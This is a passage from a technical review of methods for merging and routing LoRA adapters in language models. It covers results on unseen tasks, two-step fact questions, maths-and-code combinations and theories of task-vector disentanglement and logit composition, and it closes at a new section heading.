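On the T0 tasks, PHATGOOSE beat averaging by 11.5 points and joint training by 5.3. On the BIG-bench tests, its scores ranged from 0.4 points below averaging to 1.3 points above. The larger collection of adapters didn't help much, and the score on BIG-bench Lite fell.

The method in the last row uses test labels to pick one adapter for each dataset, so it can't be used in practice, and picking the best of so many adapters inflates its score. Still, it beats PHATGOOSE by 6 to 11 points on BIG-bench. On these tests, a router would gain more from finding the right single adapter than from mixing several. There are exceptions, such as one T0 dataset where PHATGOOSE beat the best single adapter by 10 points while almost never using that adapter.

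Ostapenko and colleagues tested Arrow with 256 adapters on ten unseen tasks, including common-sense questions and programming. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had an accuracy of 63.8% without adapters, 64.8% with all the adapters averaged and 66.6% with Arrow. The scores for Mistral 7B, in the same order, were 59.5%, 61.9% and 64.4%.

The researchers also pooled the training data and trained only ten adapters, each on a group of similar tasks. Averaging those ten scored 67.1% with Phi-2 and 64.6% with Mistral, slightly better than routing among 256 adapters. Adding Arrow raised the Phi-2 score by 0.3 points and lowered the Mistral score by 0.7. Routing therefore seems to help mainly when there are many adapters and most are irrelevant to a given input. A merge for an unseen pair usually combines only a few adapters, all chosen because they are relevant.

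Arrow is also less reliable than its results on Phi-2 and Mistral suggest. It did worse than plain averaging on all four of Muqeeth and colleagues' BIG-bench tests, and it has failed on questions that require linking two separately learned facts, as the next section describes.

All of these gains are on unseen tasks, not unseen pairs of task and language or domain. A router can do well on a new dataset by choosing one adapter trained on similar data, such as another set of common-sense questions, so these scores don't show whether it can combine a task from one adapter with a language from another.

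### Smaller pieces, trained routers and overlapping adapters

Newer systems change what the router chooses, how it learns to choose, or how it combines the chosen adapters. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiLoRA*, route among parts of adapters. A LoRA adapter of rank r is a sum of r smaller changes:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

Each part of an adapter computes aᵀx, which measures how far the input x points in the direction a, and adds that multiple of b to the output. HiLoRA first compares the whole input with 20 training examples from each adapter and selects the adapters that match best. It then decides how many parts each selected adapter can contribute, within a limited total, and for each token it uses the parts with the largest aᵀx. This should keep an adapter's useful parts and leave out those that interfere.

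The paper reports gains of up to 55% with Llama 2 7B, but that figure compares HiLoRA with a merge of all the adapters, which performed very poorly. On tasks that involve working out what a pronoun refers to, HiLoRA scored 61.6, Arrow scored 61.0, and the merge scored 7.0. Across ten groups of tasks, each tested using only adapters from the other groups, HiLoRA averaged 44.2. PHATGOOSE and an ensemble that averages the adapters' outputs both averaged 42.2, and the merge averaged 11.0.

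The merge's score is suspiciously low. Averaging LoRA outputs within each layer is equivalent to averaging the weight changes, so if the ensemble worked that way, the merge must have done something else, such as adding the changes at too high a strength or averaging LoRA's two low-rank matrices separately. HiLoRA's two-point lead over the ensemble is therefore a better estimate of its benefit than its lead over the merge. With FLAN-T5-large, HiLoRA led PHATGOOSE by an average of half a point.

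HiLoRA did better when related adapters were available. It averaged 63.4% on ten tests of whether one sentence follows from another, five of which had their own adapter. The best rival method scored 57.0%, and using each task's own adapter gave 65.1%.

*LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains the router on a mixture of tasks. It can reuse finished adapters unchanged, and the router needs only about 2,000 examples. Routers trained this way often learn to use every adapter equally, because a common training penalty discourages favouring any of them. LoRA-Mixer adds a term meant to make the choice for each token more decisive. The formula as printed rewards spreading the weight instead, but this is probably a sign error, since the measured choices became more decisive as the term grew stronger.

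LoRA-Mixer scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B on three datasets outside its training tasks. It took 0.57 seconds to generate a short answer, compared with 0.44 for the base model.

Li and colleagues also ran a small test that comes closer to unseen pairs, with 200 questions that combine medicine and maths and 200 that combine maths and programming. LoRA-Mixer scored 73.4% on the first set and 63.5% on the second, compared with 72.7% and 63.1% for MixLoRA, an earlier system that trains its adapters and router together. Each difference is about one question out of 200. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the questions and graded the answers, so the test is weak evidence of whether routing combined the two subjects better.

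Adapters that are each relevant to an input may still work poorly together. *SCALE-LoRA* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) addresses how to merge adapters once they have been chosen. If two adapters change the weights in similar directions, adding them counts the shared part twice. The method therefore starts with the largest change and removes from each later one whatever overlaps with those before it. For example, the changes (3, 0) and (2, 2) add up to (5, 2). Removing the overlap turns the second into (0, 2), so the sum becomes (3, 2). The method then stretches the new sum to the length of the original sum and blends the two.

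Zhou and Zhang tested the merge on 27 BIG-bench Hard tasks with 97 adapters and five labelled examples per task. They kept the same adapters and weights and changed only how the adapters were combined. Accuracy rose from 35.6% with the ordinary merge to 36.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.7 to 2.2 points, so the true gain may be zero. LoraHub scored 34.0% in the same setup. Combining the answers from three differently built merges scored 36.9% but took three times as many model runs. Its gain over the ordinary merge was more reliable, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.7 points.

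The paper also reports 56.3% for its method with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 40.0% for a rival method. Those results come from a different test setup, and Zhou and Zhang warn against treating them as a controlled comparison.

### A 25-point gain over a baseline below chance

Some reported gains from routing depend on very weak baselines. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Adsul, Devarangadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses merging weights for each input by finding the 100 nearest training examples across 22 datasets. An adapter gets more weight if more of these examples come from its dataset, and closer examples count for more. For the question "Where can I buy a tennis ball?", the system gave 60% of the weight to an adapter for common-sense questions and split the rest among three others.

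According to the abstract, this merge scored 70.95% on PIQA, compared with 46% for the adapter trained on PIQA. Each PIQA question describes an everyday physical goal and offers two ways to achieve it, so guessing would score about 50%. The adapter's worse-than-guessing score on its own task suggests a problem with training or scoring.

Adsul and colleagues also took their baseline scores for LoraRetriever, an earlier system, from another paper instead of running it themselves. Nearly all of those scores are even whole numbers, which suggests about 50 test questions per task. With so few questions, a score of 46% has a standard error of about seven points and is consistent with guessing.

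The merged Llama 2 7B model's 70.95% on PIQA doesn't look strong beside other models' scores. Without any adapter, Phi-2 scored 79.2% and Mistral 7B scored 81.1% in Ostapenko and colleagues' tests, and Li and colleagues report 78.5% for Llama 3 8B. The scoring may differ between papers, so a fair test would run the base model, the PIQA adapter and the merge on the same questions with the same scoring program.

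The full results are also much less favourable than the abstract suggests. Across 15 tests, the same merge averaged 63.3%, while the task-specific adapters averaged 71.7% and scored higher on ten of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the merge scored 38.9% and the task-specific adapter 84.0%. PIQA is also one of the 22 datasets used to train the adapters, so even a real gain on it wouldn't show that the method works on unseen tasks.

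### When one input needs two tasks at once

Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*, tested combinations of abilities much more directly. They wanted a phone to do two tasks on the same text, such as summarising an English conversation in Spanish. The main task was to summarise a conversation or suggest a reply. The second was to translate the result into Spanish, French or German, or to give it one of four tones, such as professional or witty. Pairing each main task with each second task gives 14 combinations.

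The researchers used three chat models with between 1 and 1.6 billion weights and trained a separate adapter for each single task. For example, they trained the summary adapter on English summaries and the Spanish adapter on translated talks. The simple merges used no examples of the combined task, so the combination was unseen.

The table shows the share of outputs that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged to have done both tasks properly. The last two columns show how many times the phone has to run its model and how much extra storage each combination takes.

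| | Summary + translation | Summary + tone | Reply + translation | Reply + tone | Runs | Extra storage (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.4 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 1 | 0 |
| One example in the prompt | 11.0 | 24.1 | 8.7 | 46.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Main-task adapter | 3.5 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 36.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.3 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 1 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 47.9 | 1 | 0 |
| LoraHub | 1.6 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 1 | 0 |
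| Two-step pipeline | 72.9 | 34.3 | 69.8 | 45.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Adapter trained on the combination | 49.9 | 16.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 1 | 57.1 |
| Merge with added calibration | 65.2 | 34.3 | 63.8 | 45.4 | 1 | 0.3 |

The pipeline runs the model with the summary or reply adapter, then runs it again on the output with the translation or tone adapter. For translated summaries, the pipeline succeeded 73% of the time, while TIES, LoraHub and averaging each succeeded less than 2% of the time. The paper's tables consistently show the pipeline scoring higher than the adapter trained on the combination, although the two scores are swapped in the text.

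The merged models usually did only one of the two tasks, for example translating a conversation without summarising it. The method of averaging the LoRA matrices doesn't explain the failure, because a merge that combined the full weight changes scored the same. The adapters may conflict, since one learned to write short texts in English and the other learned to translate everything it read. The language adapter that Chronopoulou and colleagues used for summaries, by contrast, had learned only to predict text, so it had no competing task.

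Replies with a changed tone are a weaker test than summaries in Spanish, because a reply can easily sound casual by accident. The models passed the tone test a third of the time with no adapter, and TIES slightly outperformed the pipeline on it.

The pipeline's main disadvantage is that it needs a second run, although for summaries this run takes less compute than the first because the model reads only the short summary. The pipeline also extends to three tasks. When the researchers asked for a summary in a professional tone and another language, a three-step pipeline succeeded 43.8% of the time, while averaging almost never did.

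The adapter trained on the combination needs only one run, but a phone would need about 800 MB to store one for each of the 14 combinations. Bohdal and colleagues' method, Learnable Calibration, avoids most of this storage. It starts with the average of the two adapters and trains a small correction on 10,000 examples of the combined task. The version in the table adds about 166,000 weights, compared with 30 million for a full adapter.

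The two original adapters add little to the correction. Trained without them, the correction still scored 63.2% on translated summaries, two points less than with them. The full adapter also seems to have been a weak baseline, since the much smaller correction beat it by 13 points. The researchers trained the full adapter at a tenth of the learning rate, and there were only about 12,500 training summaries. On translated replies, which had 225,000 training examples, the full adapter did better than the correction alone.

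The pipeline was the only method that did well on translated summaries and replies without training on the combined task. The study didn't include a router that changes the mix of adapters from token to token, such as PHATGOOSE or Arrow. This might avoid some of the conflict between adapters, but it would have to beat a pipeline that already uses each adapter separately on the kind of text it was trained for.

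## Combining separately learned facts and skills

To say where someone's spouse lives, a model must identify the spouse and then recall where that person lives. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, used such questions to test whether merged adapters can link facts they learned separately. One adapter learned who is married to whom, another learned where people live, and neither was trained on questions about where someone's spouse lives. The study appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, but the numbers below come from its 2025 preprint.

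This test uses false or made-up facts, so unlike most tests of unseen pairs, it can rule out that the base model already had the ability.

### Two adapters with half the answer each

The researchers wrote 100 chains of two facts, such as "Narik is married to Frosk" and "Frosk lives in Zint", and phrased each in 50 ways, keeping a few phrasings for testing. One version used invented names and places, and another used real ones in false statements, for example that Barack Obama is married to Madonna and that Madonna lives in Mumbai. They tested six models with 3 to 70 billion weights, three Qwen2.5 models and three of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models. They combined the adapters either by averaging them or with Arrow, which picks adapters for each token based on the input directions each adapter changes most.

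| Accuracy on two-step questions (%), lowest to highest of six models | Invented names and places | Real names and places |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the two adapters | 0–6 | 2.9–7.8 |
| Arrow with the two adapters | 0–6 | 1–8.8 |
| One adapter trained on both sets of facts | 0–3 | 5.9–10.9 |
| Averaging, plus an adapter for two-step questions | 2–41 | 10.8–56.9 |
| Arrow, plus an adapter for two-step questions | 19–97 | 73.5–100 |

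With two adapters, neither method reached 10%. The last two rows add a third adapter, which apparently learned the answers to the two-step questions directly and scored 100% on its own. Arrow usually selected this adapter when it was available, but couldn't build the answer from two adapters that each had half of it.

The third row matters most for judging merging. It shows what the preprint calls a "mixed two-hop expert", which appears to be one adapter trained on both sets of facts. This model averaged 8.7% with real names, compared with about 5% for the merges, and almost always failed with invented names. Because joint training did nearly as badly, most of the failure comes from how fine-tuning stores facts rather than from the merge.

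### Why the sum is a blend of two answers

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a calculation for a very small network. Write φ(p) for the numbers that the network computes from a prompt p before it looks up an answer. Suppose an adapter has to change the answer to p from an old one to a new one. The smallest weight change that does this is:

ΔW = (new − old) φ(p)ᵀ / ‖φ(p)‖²

Here "new" and "old" are the vectors that stand for the two answers. Given a different prompt q, the same adapter adds this to the output:

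(new − old) · s, where s = φ(p) · φ(q) / ‖φ(p)‖²

The adapter adds its stored answer in proportion to s, which is 1 if q is the training prompt and usually gets smaller as q resembles it less.

Suppose one adapter has learned that Narik's spouse is Frosk, and another that Frosk lives in Zint. The question "Where does Narik's spouse live?" partly resembles both "Who is Narik's spouse?" and "Where does Frosk live?", so the spouse adapter adds some of the answer Frosk, the home adapter adds some of the answer Zint, and the sum is a blend of the two. A correct calculation would look up the spouse first and then use that result to look up the home, but adding adapters never does this.

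Making the home adapter stronger would make Zint outweigh Frosk, but this solves the problem only if the adapter stores a single home. Suppose there is a second couple, Dabix and Orla, and Orla lives in Velm. The table shows how much the two adapters might add to each possible answer.

| Question | Frosk | Orla | Zint | Velm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Narik's spouse live? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
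| Where does Dabix's spouse live? | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither question mentions Frosk or Orla, so both resemble the home adapter's training prompts equally, and the adapter raises each city's score by the same amount for both questions. Doubling the adapter's strength raises the scores of Zint and Velm together, so the model still can't select the right city for each question.

The proof covers a one-layer network in which only the fact-storing weights change and training finds the smallest change that fits. Real models have dozens of layers, so an early layer could in principle find Frosk and a later one could use the result to find Zint. The proof's reasoning also applies to a single adapter trained on both sets of facts, since that adapter would add stored answers by resemblance as well. This fits the experiment, but the proof therefore gives no reason to prefer joint training to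 merging.

### The same failure without any merging

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans had already found the problem in single models. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces. For 450 chains linking a marriage to a birthplace, the training data also included the question that combines the two facts, answered both directly and with written steps. For another 243 chains, it included only the separate facts.

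On those 243 chains, the models recalled the separate facts. They did well on two-step questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they answered directly.

The researchers also tested whether the facts were in the wrong layers. They trained the first fact of each chain only in the early layers of Llama 3 and the second only in later ones, so that the lookups could happen in the right order. Direct answers stayed close to chance. Having enough layers in the right order is therefore not sufficient, so it is less of a weakness that Chen and colleagues' proof is limited to one layer.

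Llama 3 8B did better when only the first fact was new. After learning an invented person's favourite programming language, it could sometimes identify that language's creator. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, although the model could recall about 65% of the second facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning trains a model to output the name that links the two facts, but in a form unsuitable for looking up the second fact.

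*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found strong evidence for this explanation. Shi used LoRA adapters to change facts such as a person's country of citizenship, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on 213 such questions was about 30%. With their original knowledge, the three models had answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly. Between a quarter and just over half of the errors named the linking entity itself, such as Japan instead of its head of state. A blend of two answers would produce this kind of mistake.

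Shi then replaced the fine-tuned models' internal representation at the words describing the person's country with the base model's representation for the new country's name. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28% to about 55%, without changing the model's stored information about heads of state. Training the adapters to produce that representation themselves raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 62–71%, depending on the model.

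These results are for single adapters, and the second fact came from pretraining. They don't show that two adapters trained this way would work together once merged, but they make merging them a promising thing to try.

Merging can also damage the facts each model learned, leaving few to link. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) stored documents in separate adapters and merged the five most relevant to each question. Averaging, joining the adapters' matrices, TIES and DARE all failed. The paper attributes this to combining independently trained adapters, whichever method is used. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses a trained network to merge adapters. With Qwen3 8B, the correct document's adapter scored 54.8 out of 100 alone, but merges of 20 and 50 adapters scored 24.2 and 21.5. The model without any adapter scored 5.0.

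### Worked examples let the adapters combine

Chen and colleagues got far better results by adding examples about other people to both adapters' training data. For the test with real names, the added examples used invented names. They included separate facts about marriages and homes, as well as two-step questions with worked answers that gave the spouse, then the spouse's home, then the conclusion.

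With Arrow, accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, while averaging the same adapters still gave only 2% to 14.7%. A likely reason is that writing out the steps splits one hard question into two easy ones. Arrow can then give more weight to the spouse adapter for the first and the home adapter for the second, while averaging keeps both at half strength throughout.

The researchers then left out parts of the added data to see which mattered. All the scores are for Arrow.

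| Added to the training data | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 1–8.8 |
| Separate facts and worked answers | 85.3 | 73.5–95.1 |
| Same, but two-step answers without the steps | 2.9 | 1–11.8 |
| Full examples, spouse adapter only | 8.8 | 8.8–12.7 |
| Full examples, home adapter only | 35.3 | 10.8–35.3 |
| Worked answers only | 61.8 | 40.2–87.3 |
| Worked answers and the adapter's own kind of fact | 75.5 | 27.5–89.9 |
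| Worked answers about other pairs of relations | 82.4 | 43.1–92.2 |

Both adapters need the written steps. Two-step examples without them did not help. The separate facts helped the smallest model a lot, but the largest model scored 87.3% with worked answers alone, close to the 90.3% it reached with everything.

In the last row, the spouse adapter was trained on examples about where people's spouses study, and the home adapter on examples about where people's children live. Neither was trained on examples about where a spouse lives. This setup provides the study's best evidence that adapters can reach an unseen combination, and for five of the six models it worked nearly as well as the full set.

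Chen and colleagues conclude that reusing adapters depends more on shallow pattern matching than on logical integration. That seems too harsh for this last result, where the pattern is to answer one question and use the answer in the next, which is a good way to solve the problem. But if the question can be split in two beforehand, a simpler alternative is to query the spouse adapter first and the home adapter second, much like the pipeline that beat merging for translated summaries.

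Familiarity with the names also mattered. The researchers swapped the roles, adding worked examples with real names and then testing invented facts. The three Qwen models scored at most 10.8%, while the DeepSeek models, which had already learned to reason in writing, scored between 42.2% and 64.7%.

In another test, three possible first relations and two possible second ones gave six two-step combinations. Chen and colleagues trained an adapter on each of the five relations and on each of five combinations, then combined all ten adapters and tested them on the sixth combination. Even with adapters for both of its relations and for every other combination, averaging scored at most 2%, and Arrow scored between 0.8% and 21.1%. The training answers apparently didn't include written steps, which may be why the results were so much worse than in the test with other pairs of relations.

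### From easier to harder maths problems

The researchers also tried a more realistic task, GSM-Symbolic, which contains new versions of 100 school maths problems, made by changing the names and numbers. A harder set adds one condition to each problem, and the hardest adds two. In one example, the first condition is a price that changes after 25 minutes and the second is a discount.

One adapter learned from the original set, and another learned from the set with one added condition. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems with two added conditions.

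| Accuracy (%) | Base model | Averaging | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 47 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 68 | 34 | 27 |

Averaging cut the accuracy of both specialised maths models by about half. The general model went from five correct answers to ten, which could be chance, but it also started with much less maths ability to lose.

Part of the damage probably came from the training data. The maths models can solve problems by writing code, but the adapters learned from solutions in ordinary language. After averaging, the smaller maths model's share of answers in code fell from 12% to zero, and its share with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. The reported scores compare merges only with base models, so they can't separate the effect of merging from that of training on these solutions.

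This also differs from linking two facts. Both adapters learned the same skill at different levels of difficulty, and neither was trained on examples with two added conditions. The test measures whether merging extends a skill beyond what either adapter learned, which is arguably harder than combining two skills.

Chen and colleagues then trained the adapters on solutions written as reusable code. GPT-4o produced each code template from all three versions of a problem, including the hardest, so some information about the target problems reached the adapters. Even so, only one of eight merges beat its base model, scoring 20% against 18%. In the version published in 2026, Chen and colleagues add tests of code generation across languages and of history and geography questions. They are somewhat more optimistic there, saying that reuse can succeed when the training sets share a reasoning pattern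 or reusable code.

### Joining a maths adapter and a code adapter

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) report a case where merging worked better than joint training. Their main test is GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school maths problems with very large numbers, such as five pies each cut into 425,558 pieces. Language models often get such arithmetic wrong, so the model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it. The task requires maths to understand the problem and coding to write a working program.

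The researchers trained one Llama 7B adapter on maths problems and another on general coding instructions. Their merging method, CAT, gives each adapter its own weight in each layer. They learn these weights with both adapters frozen, in one pass over a mixture drawn from the two adapters' training sets and about 5% of their size. The mixture contains no GSM-Hard problems. Once learned, the weights are the same for every input, unlike those of a router.

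| | GSM-Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9 |
| Code adapter | 8.0 |
| Maths adapter | 14.2 |
| Joint training | 18.8 |
| CAT | 21.1 |

The jointly trained adapter had twice the rank of the others, so it had as many parameters as the two merged adapters together. Repeating CAT with three random seeds gave an average of 21.6%, with a spread of about 1.1 points, so the lead over joint training looks real, if small. Learning the merging weights also worked better than fixing them all at 0.5. TIES and DARE did worse than joint training, even with the best of the settings tried for each.

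Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither adapter could solve alone. The code adapter gained about 2 points over the base model and the maths adapter about 8, so together they should solve at most 16% of the problems, but the merged model solved 21%.

The researchers acknowledge that this assumes each adapter still solves every problem the base model solved. Without that assumption, the two adapters could between them solve up to 22.2% of the problems, more than the merged model did. Counting the problems that only the merged model solved would answer the question directly.

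A later replication, *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025), suggests where some of the gain comes from. It reports similar scores for the separate adapters and counts how often each model wrote a program that wouldn't run. The last column shows the share of programs that ran and gave the correct answer, out of all programs that ran, assuming the test used all 1,319 problems.

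| | Accuracy (%) | Invalid programs | Correct among working programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code adapter | 8.0 | 159 | 9.1 |
| Maths adapter | 11.8 | 562 | 20.5 |
| TIES | 10.6 | 223 | 12.8 |
| TSV | 13.5 | 224 | 16.2 |
| The paper's own merge | 15.7 | 201 | 18.5 |

The maths adapter's programs were the most likely to be correct when they ran, but more than 40% of them didn't run. The best merge's working programs were slightly less accurate, but it produced far more of them. This comparison is rough because the maths problems for which programs ran may have been easier. The merge seems to have kept most of the maths adapter's reasoning and gained the code adapter's ability to write valid programs. This combination is useful even though it doesn't require better reasoning than the maths adapter already had.

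The other results in *LoRA Soups* are less clear. On 50 questions about a Dungeons & Dragons manual, CAT beat most of the alternatives, but systems that looked up passages in the manual did better. On biomedical reading questions, GPT-4 preferred CAT's answers, although they had the least word overlap with the reference answers. Overlap was below 5% for every model, so this measure is nearly useless here. With three prompt formats instead of two, joint training beat every method of merging the adapters.

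### The dispute over data and difficulty

Chen and colleagues reply that GSM-Hard mostly changes the size of the numbers. The questions otherwise look like those in GSM8K, and the maths adapter learned from an expanded version of that dataset. This fairly limits the result, because the adapter had already practised the reasoning the test requires, and only expressing that reasoning as code is new.

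They also argue that methods like CAT need additional data specific to the task. That criticism applies less to the GSM-Hard experiment, which set the weights using data from the two separate skills. A team would still need some of the adapters' training data, which publishers often don't share, but no examples of the combined task.

For the spouse questions with real names, Chen and colleagues did use target data. They learned CAT's weights from half of the two-step questions and tested it on the other half, again with Llama 7B. CAT scored 21%, compared with 3% to 4% for averaging, TIES and Arrow. With perhaps 50 test questions, CAT's score could easily be off by six points or more, but its lead is large. This suggests that well-chosen weights help even with linked facts, though the merged model still failed on about four in five questions, even with weights learned from the same kind of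 question.

The objection about data applies much more strongly to methods that need labels for the target task. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested several such methods with 958 user-published adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 62 tasks, they used 100 labelled examples to choose adapters and set their weights.

| | Average accuracy (%) |
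|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7 |
| Averaging 30 random adapters | 49.6 |
| Best adapters, with tuned weights | 65.2 |
| New adapter trained on the same 100 examples | 65.7 |
| New adapter merged with the best published ones | 67.5 |
| New adapter merged with adapters of random numbers | 67.2 |

Tuned merging improved greatly on the base model but did no better than training a new adapter on the 100 examples. Merging the new adapter with published ones gained almost two points, but merging it with adapters full of random numbers gained nearly as much, so most of that gain can't come from skills in the published adapters. The merges did better when Liu and colleagues used adapters they had trained themselves on closely related tasks, which shows that sufficiently relevant adapters can pass on useful skills.

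This criticism doesn't apply to CAT's result on GSM-Hard, which used no target labels and combined two clearly relevant adapters. Neither side has yet tested the other's claim on equal terms. Researchers could do so by setting CAT's weights for the spouse questions using only the separate marriage and home facts, as *LoRA Soups* did for maths and code, and then repeating the test with adapters also trained on worked examples.

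The two tests also require different kinds of combination. In the spouse test, the second lookup can't begin until the first has produced a name in a usable form. In the maths and code test, one adapter can guide the reasoning while the other guides how the model writes it down. Maths in Swahili probably falls between the two. The model has to interpret the question before solving it, but if the base model already represents Swahili and English sentences in similar ways, the maths adapter may receive input it can use.

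## What predicts whether a combination will work

Researchers have proposed several ways to predict how well a merge will do, but most concern whether the merged model keeps what the original models learned. A team that wants a Swahili maths model needs to know whether merging can produce an ability that none of the original models had. A merge that looks ideal for keeping existing abilities can be useless for this.

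### Merging without interference

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, describe the ideal merge using a property called weight disentanglement. Each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, and the sets don't overlap. A network f is disentangled if adding all the task vectors, at any strengths αₜ in a given range, has this effect on an input x:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) if x is in Dₜ

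f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of the sets

If one fine-tuned model learned to classify cars and another learned to classify handwritten digits, the merged model treats cars exactly as the first would, digits exactly as the second would, and everything else as the base model would. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition.

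Suppose one model was fine-tuned on English maths and the other on ordinary Swahili text. A maths problem in Swahili is in neither training set, so the second line of the definition applies and a perfectly disentangled merge gives the base model's answer. The merge therefore adds nothing on the combination it was made for. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from the definition. Counting the problem as Swahili text doesn't help, because the merged model would then answer like the Swahili text model, which was never fine-tuned on maths. If the problem counted as both, the two sets would overlap and the definition wouldn't apply.

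Whether a merge works on an unseen pair depends on whether its task vectors have useful effects on inputs outside their own training data. The effects on such inputs can also be harmful. In Tam and colleagues' language experiment, the two methods that did best on held-in pairs did worst on unseen ones, where they scored below the base model.

The usual measure of disentanglement doesn't distinguish useful effects of merging from harmful ones. It compares the merged model's answers with each constituent model's answers on that constituent's own task, and adds up the rates at which they differ. If merging two models changes 4% of the answers on one task and 6% on the other, the error is 0.10. The measure uses no inputs from outside both tasks, where an unseen combination would fall.

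Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, even on the tasks the separate models were fine-tuned for. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues merged models for eight image datasets, using the smallest of three CLIP models. Merging raised accuracy from the base model's 48.4% to 71.4%, which was 76.5% of what the separate models achieved. They then replaced each fine-tuned network with a linear approximation around the base weights. Merging these approximations preserved more of their separate accuracy (81.9%), but they were much less accurate than the original networks, so the merged model scored only 57.1%. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start worked best, giving a merged model with 76.5% accuracy.

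Liu and colleagues propose that disentanglement occurs because different tasks use different internal features. They prove that using different features is sufficient if the linear approximation holds, but acknowledge that real tasks often share features. Some sharing is desirable for unseen pairs, because English maths training can help with a Swahili maths problem only if the problem activates the features that the training changed.

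The training method OrthoReg pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with each other, because separate features should produce perpendicular columns. The OrthoReg paper reports nearly perpendicular columns in CLIP, but this is weak evidence for separate features, since random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too.

### Adding output scores

A second theory gives more reason to expect success on unseen pairs. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine models' predictions for the next token instead of their weights. With two fine-tuned models, the rule is:

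p(combined) ∝ p₁ × p₂ / p(base)

This rule adds the two models' log-probabilities and subtracts the base model's, much as task arithmetic does with weights. The table applies it to invented probabilities for a Swahili maths problem whose answer is eight. In Swahili, eight is "nane" and seven is "saba".

| Next word | Base model | English maths | Swahili text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
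| seven | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| nane | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| saba | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For "nane", the calculation is 0.15 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 0.60. The combined model's most probable answer is therefore the right number in the right language, although the maths model's is "eight" and the Swahili model's is "saba". The combination works because the maths model changes only the probability of each number, the Swahili model changes only the probability of each language, and the two choices are independent.

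Kumar and colleagues prove that the rule is correct under conditions of this kind. In the simplest version, each model differs from the base model only at its own positions in the output. In another, each model has a skill that it uses at certain steps, and no step requires two skills. In the most general version, the models can change different abstract features, such as language and number, at the same position.

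The theory therefore predicts success on Swahili maths if the maths model improves the choice of number even when the question is in Swahili, and the Swahili model doesn't change that choice. If the maths model can't process the question and predicts the same thing as the base model, the ratio p₁/p(base) is 1 and the combined model is identical to the Swahili model.

It also suggests a way around the discouraging result for disentanglement. A language model predicts one token at a time, so each step of a solution can count as a separate input. In a Swahili solution, a line of arithmetic may resemble the maths model's training data and the sentence before it may resemble the Swahili model's, even if the whole problem resembles neither.

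The researchers first tested the rule on small networks trained from scratch. One network replaced every A in a string with K, another replaced every M with B, and the base model copied the string unchanged. The merged model made both replacements correctly in every test string. It therefore succeeded on an unseen combination, but the task was designed to meet the theory's conditions.

Their second test combined maths and coding versions of Gemma 2 2B.

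| Score (%) | Base model | Coding model | Maths model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (maths) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combination beat the coding model on both coding tests, by ten problems out of 164 on HumanEval+, but lost some maths ability. All four tests measure skills that one of the models had trained on. When the researchers added more models, the output became gibberish, probably because the models differed in when they stopped writing.

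Combining predictions also requires running every model for each token, so it lacks the main practical advantage of merging. Kumar and colleagues show that adding weights has the same effect as combining predictions only when the models are linear. For ordinary networks, they point to weight disentanglement as the counterpart of their conditions, but they don't prove that the two methods give the same output. They also didn't compare their method with a weight merge, so it is unclear how far the theory applies to merging.

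### Paths between English and target-language adapters

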